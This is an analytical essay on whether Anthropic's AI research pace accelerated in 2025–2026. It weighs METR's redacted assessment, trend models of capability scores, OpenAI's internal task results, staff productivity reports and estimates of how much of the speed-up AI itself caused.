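Scores from later models help distinguish a rise in the rate from a one-time jump. Suppose Anthropic's rate rose from 15 to 29 points a year in October 2025. By April 2026, its models would be 7 points above their old path, but a single 7-point jump that month would put them at the same level. With only the jump, they would stay 7 points above the path, whereas with the higher rate they would be 10.5 points above it in July and 14 in October. The difference between the two predictions grows by 3.5 points a quarter, more than twice the noise assumed for one score.

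METR examined Anthropic's scores for three internal models from this period. The Indian Express lists them as Model 2 (training completed in July), Model 3 (August and September) and Model 4 (September and October). Model 2 did not look like an acceleration, since it scored only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5, or about a month of progress, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. thezvi guesses that this score understates the progress, because Anthropic built the model for internal research and may have left out some general skills. The case against a simple jump therefore depends heavily on the two later models.

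Six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and its figure was 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. The sequence of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 could come from a pace that was still increasing or from a single earlier change, because estimates approach a new rate gradually. To tell which, an analyst would have to estimate the rate at several past dates from the same final dataset.

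Training computation offers another possible source of a jump. Todd notes that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. With the average benefit of computation that Ho and colleagues estimated, five times as much training computation would add

0.168 × ln 5 × 24 ≈ 6.5 ECI points

and their range of 0.12 to 0.20 for the first number gives 4.6 to 7.7 points. Ordinary growth in computation already accounts for part of this, so the jump above trend would be smaller. Companies can't make such large increases in every generation, and afterwards growth would return to its old rate. But METR, which had Anthropic's figures, is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration over the year as a whole.

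A faster pace can also last for a year or two and then end. *METR Time Horizons*, the LessWrong post on METR's January update, puts the growth of horizons at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. But it predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and companies can no longer expand it faster than their other computing. A jump term would not capture this, because the rate itself is higher for a while. The filter would estimate the increase correctly, but it would be a mistake to extend that increase for many years.

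### What outsiders can check

METR's full report to Anthropic was about 100 pages long. METR says that much of the redacted evidence allows several interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic are unsure how to combine it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In his post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors speed up too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

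METR also had access to a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. No current method can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording conveyed more certainty than the evidence allowed.

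METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

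The redactions don't make the estimate wrong, and METR had reason to protect its reputation for independence. But an outside analyst can't rerun the calculation with a jump term, different noise settings or another set of models. A nowcast should therefore use METR's factor only as a comparison, or as one noisy observation of Anthropic's rate, with a standard deviation large enough to reflect METR's range of 1.3 to 3. Adding it to a series that already contains the same models' scores would count the evidence twice.

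### OpenAI's internal tasks

Records of real work can help check whether the speed-up extends beyond benchmarks. OpenAI's real-work horizon grew slowly from June to October 2026, as Naam stresses, which suggests that the speed-up comes from training for the tests rather than a general acceleration.

Over a longer period, the same company's figures look less discouraging. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 23% of its two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 46% in October. At METR's trend of one doubling every 129 days, the time horizon grows by 1.65 doublings in seven months. With the success curve's slope of 0.8 used earlier, the expected rise is

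1.65 × ln 2 × 0.8 = 0.92 logits

which would take the success rate from 23% to about 43%. At 1.9 times that pace, it would have reached about 63%. The actual figure of 46% therefore matches the older trend and shows no sign of a further doubling.

This comparison is sensitive to the slope, which nobody has published for OpenAI's tasks. With a slope of 1.2, the old trend predicts 54%, more than OpenAI's agents achieved. OpenAI also changed its method between September and November. OpenAI and Anthropic could be progressing at different speeds, so OpenAI's figures don't rule out an acceleration at Anthropic. But they are evidence against applying Anthropic's factor to the whole industry, as is METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers.

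### How much of the rise AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, though Infobae notes that METR calls this number very uncertain. If the rate rose by 14 points a year, an 80% share would be about 11 points.

An estimate of the rate cannot show how much of it AI contributed. The filter uses only capability scores, which depend on the total rate. The scores and the likelihood would be the same whether AI contributed 11 points and other causes 3, or the other way round. Adding data on staff, computation and AI use to the model helps little when all of them grow together. To measure AI's contribution, an analyst needs to know how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI's help, and nobody observed that.

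METR therefore used other evidence. It says it can confidently rule out faster growth in training computation, which leaves AI, additional staff, better data and new ideas from people as possible causes. METR had data on headcount and on which employees contributed to which advances, so it could assess some of these alternatives, but readers can't see most of that evidence. METR also says that non-AI causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since.

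If the acceleration had been a steady 14 points a year since October 2025 while AI's part of it grew from 4 points to 11, the other causes would have had to shrink from 10 points to 3. That could happen if, for example, the benefit of a new training method wore off as AI took over more work. If the other causes shrank by less, the total rate must have kept rising during the year, and a single factor of 1.9 would understate the latest pace.

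Interviews and surveys provided a second kind of evidence. Staff who used the strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If AI speeds up only a share s of the company's work by a factor u, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s / u)

With s at 55% and u at 12, the company works twice as fast. With u at 6, it works 1.8 times as fast, so doubling the individual gain u adds only about a tenth to the overall speed. The answers are therefore compatible with a doubling, but also with a much smaller or larger speed-up, depending on s.

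Self-reports may also be exaggerated. METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

The amount of code that staff produce is easier to count. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) uses this figure in several standard economic models and concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025. If half of the new lines added nothing, useful code would have increased only fourfold. Others at METR disagree with the calculation's assumptions and conclusion.

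More research output does not produce an equal increase in the rate of progress either. New ideas become harder to find, and researchers need computers to test them. METR says a substantial acceleration would be surprising for these reasons, since it would probably require a notable increase in other inputs. For example, if the rate of progress depended equally on research labour and on computation for experiments, in the form

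rate ∝ √(labour × computation)

then doubling the rate with the same computation would take four times as much effective labour. Kwa's lower bound of 2 would raise it by only 41%. This formula is only an illustration, and nobody has established the right exponents for AI research.

How the higher rate is likely to change depends on its cause. A benefit from hiring or a new training method may fade, whereas a benefit from AI could grow with each new model. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, but it changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times and is not confident in this conclusion. According to KSL, METR also says that AI on its own still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

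A laboratory could get better evidence about the cause by randomly assigning some research projects to use an older model for two months and comparing their results with those of projects using the newest one. This would measure the newest model's effect on individual projects without relying on researchers' estimates of their own productivity. It would not measure the effect on the whole company, because faster projects compete with one another for the same computers.
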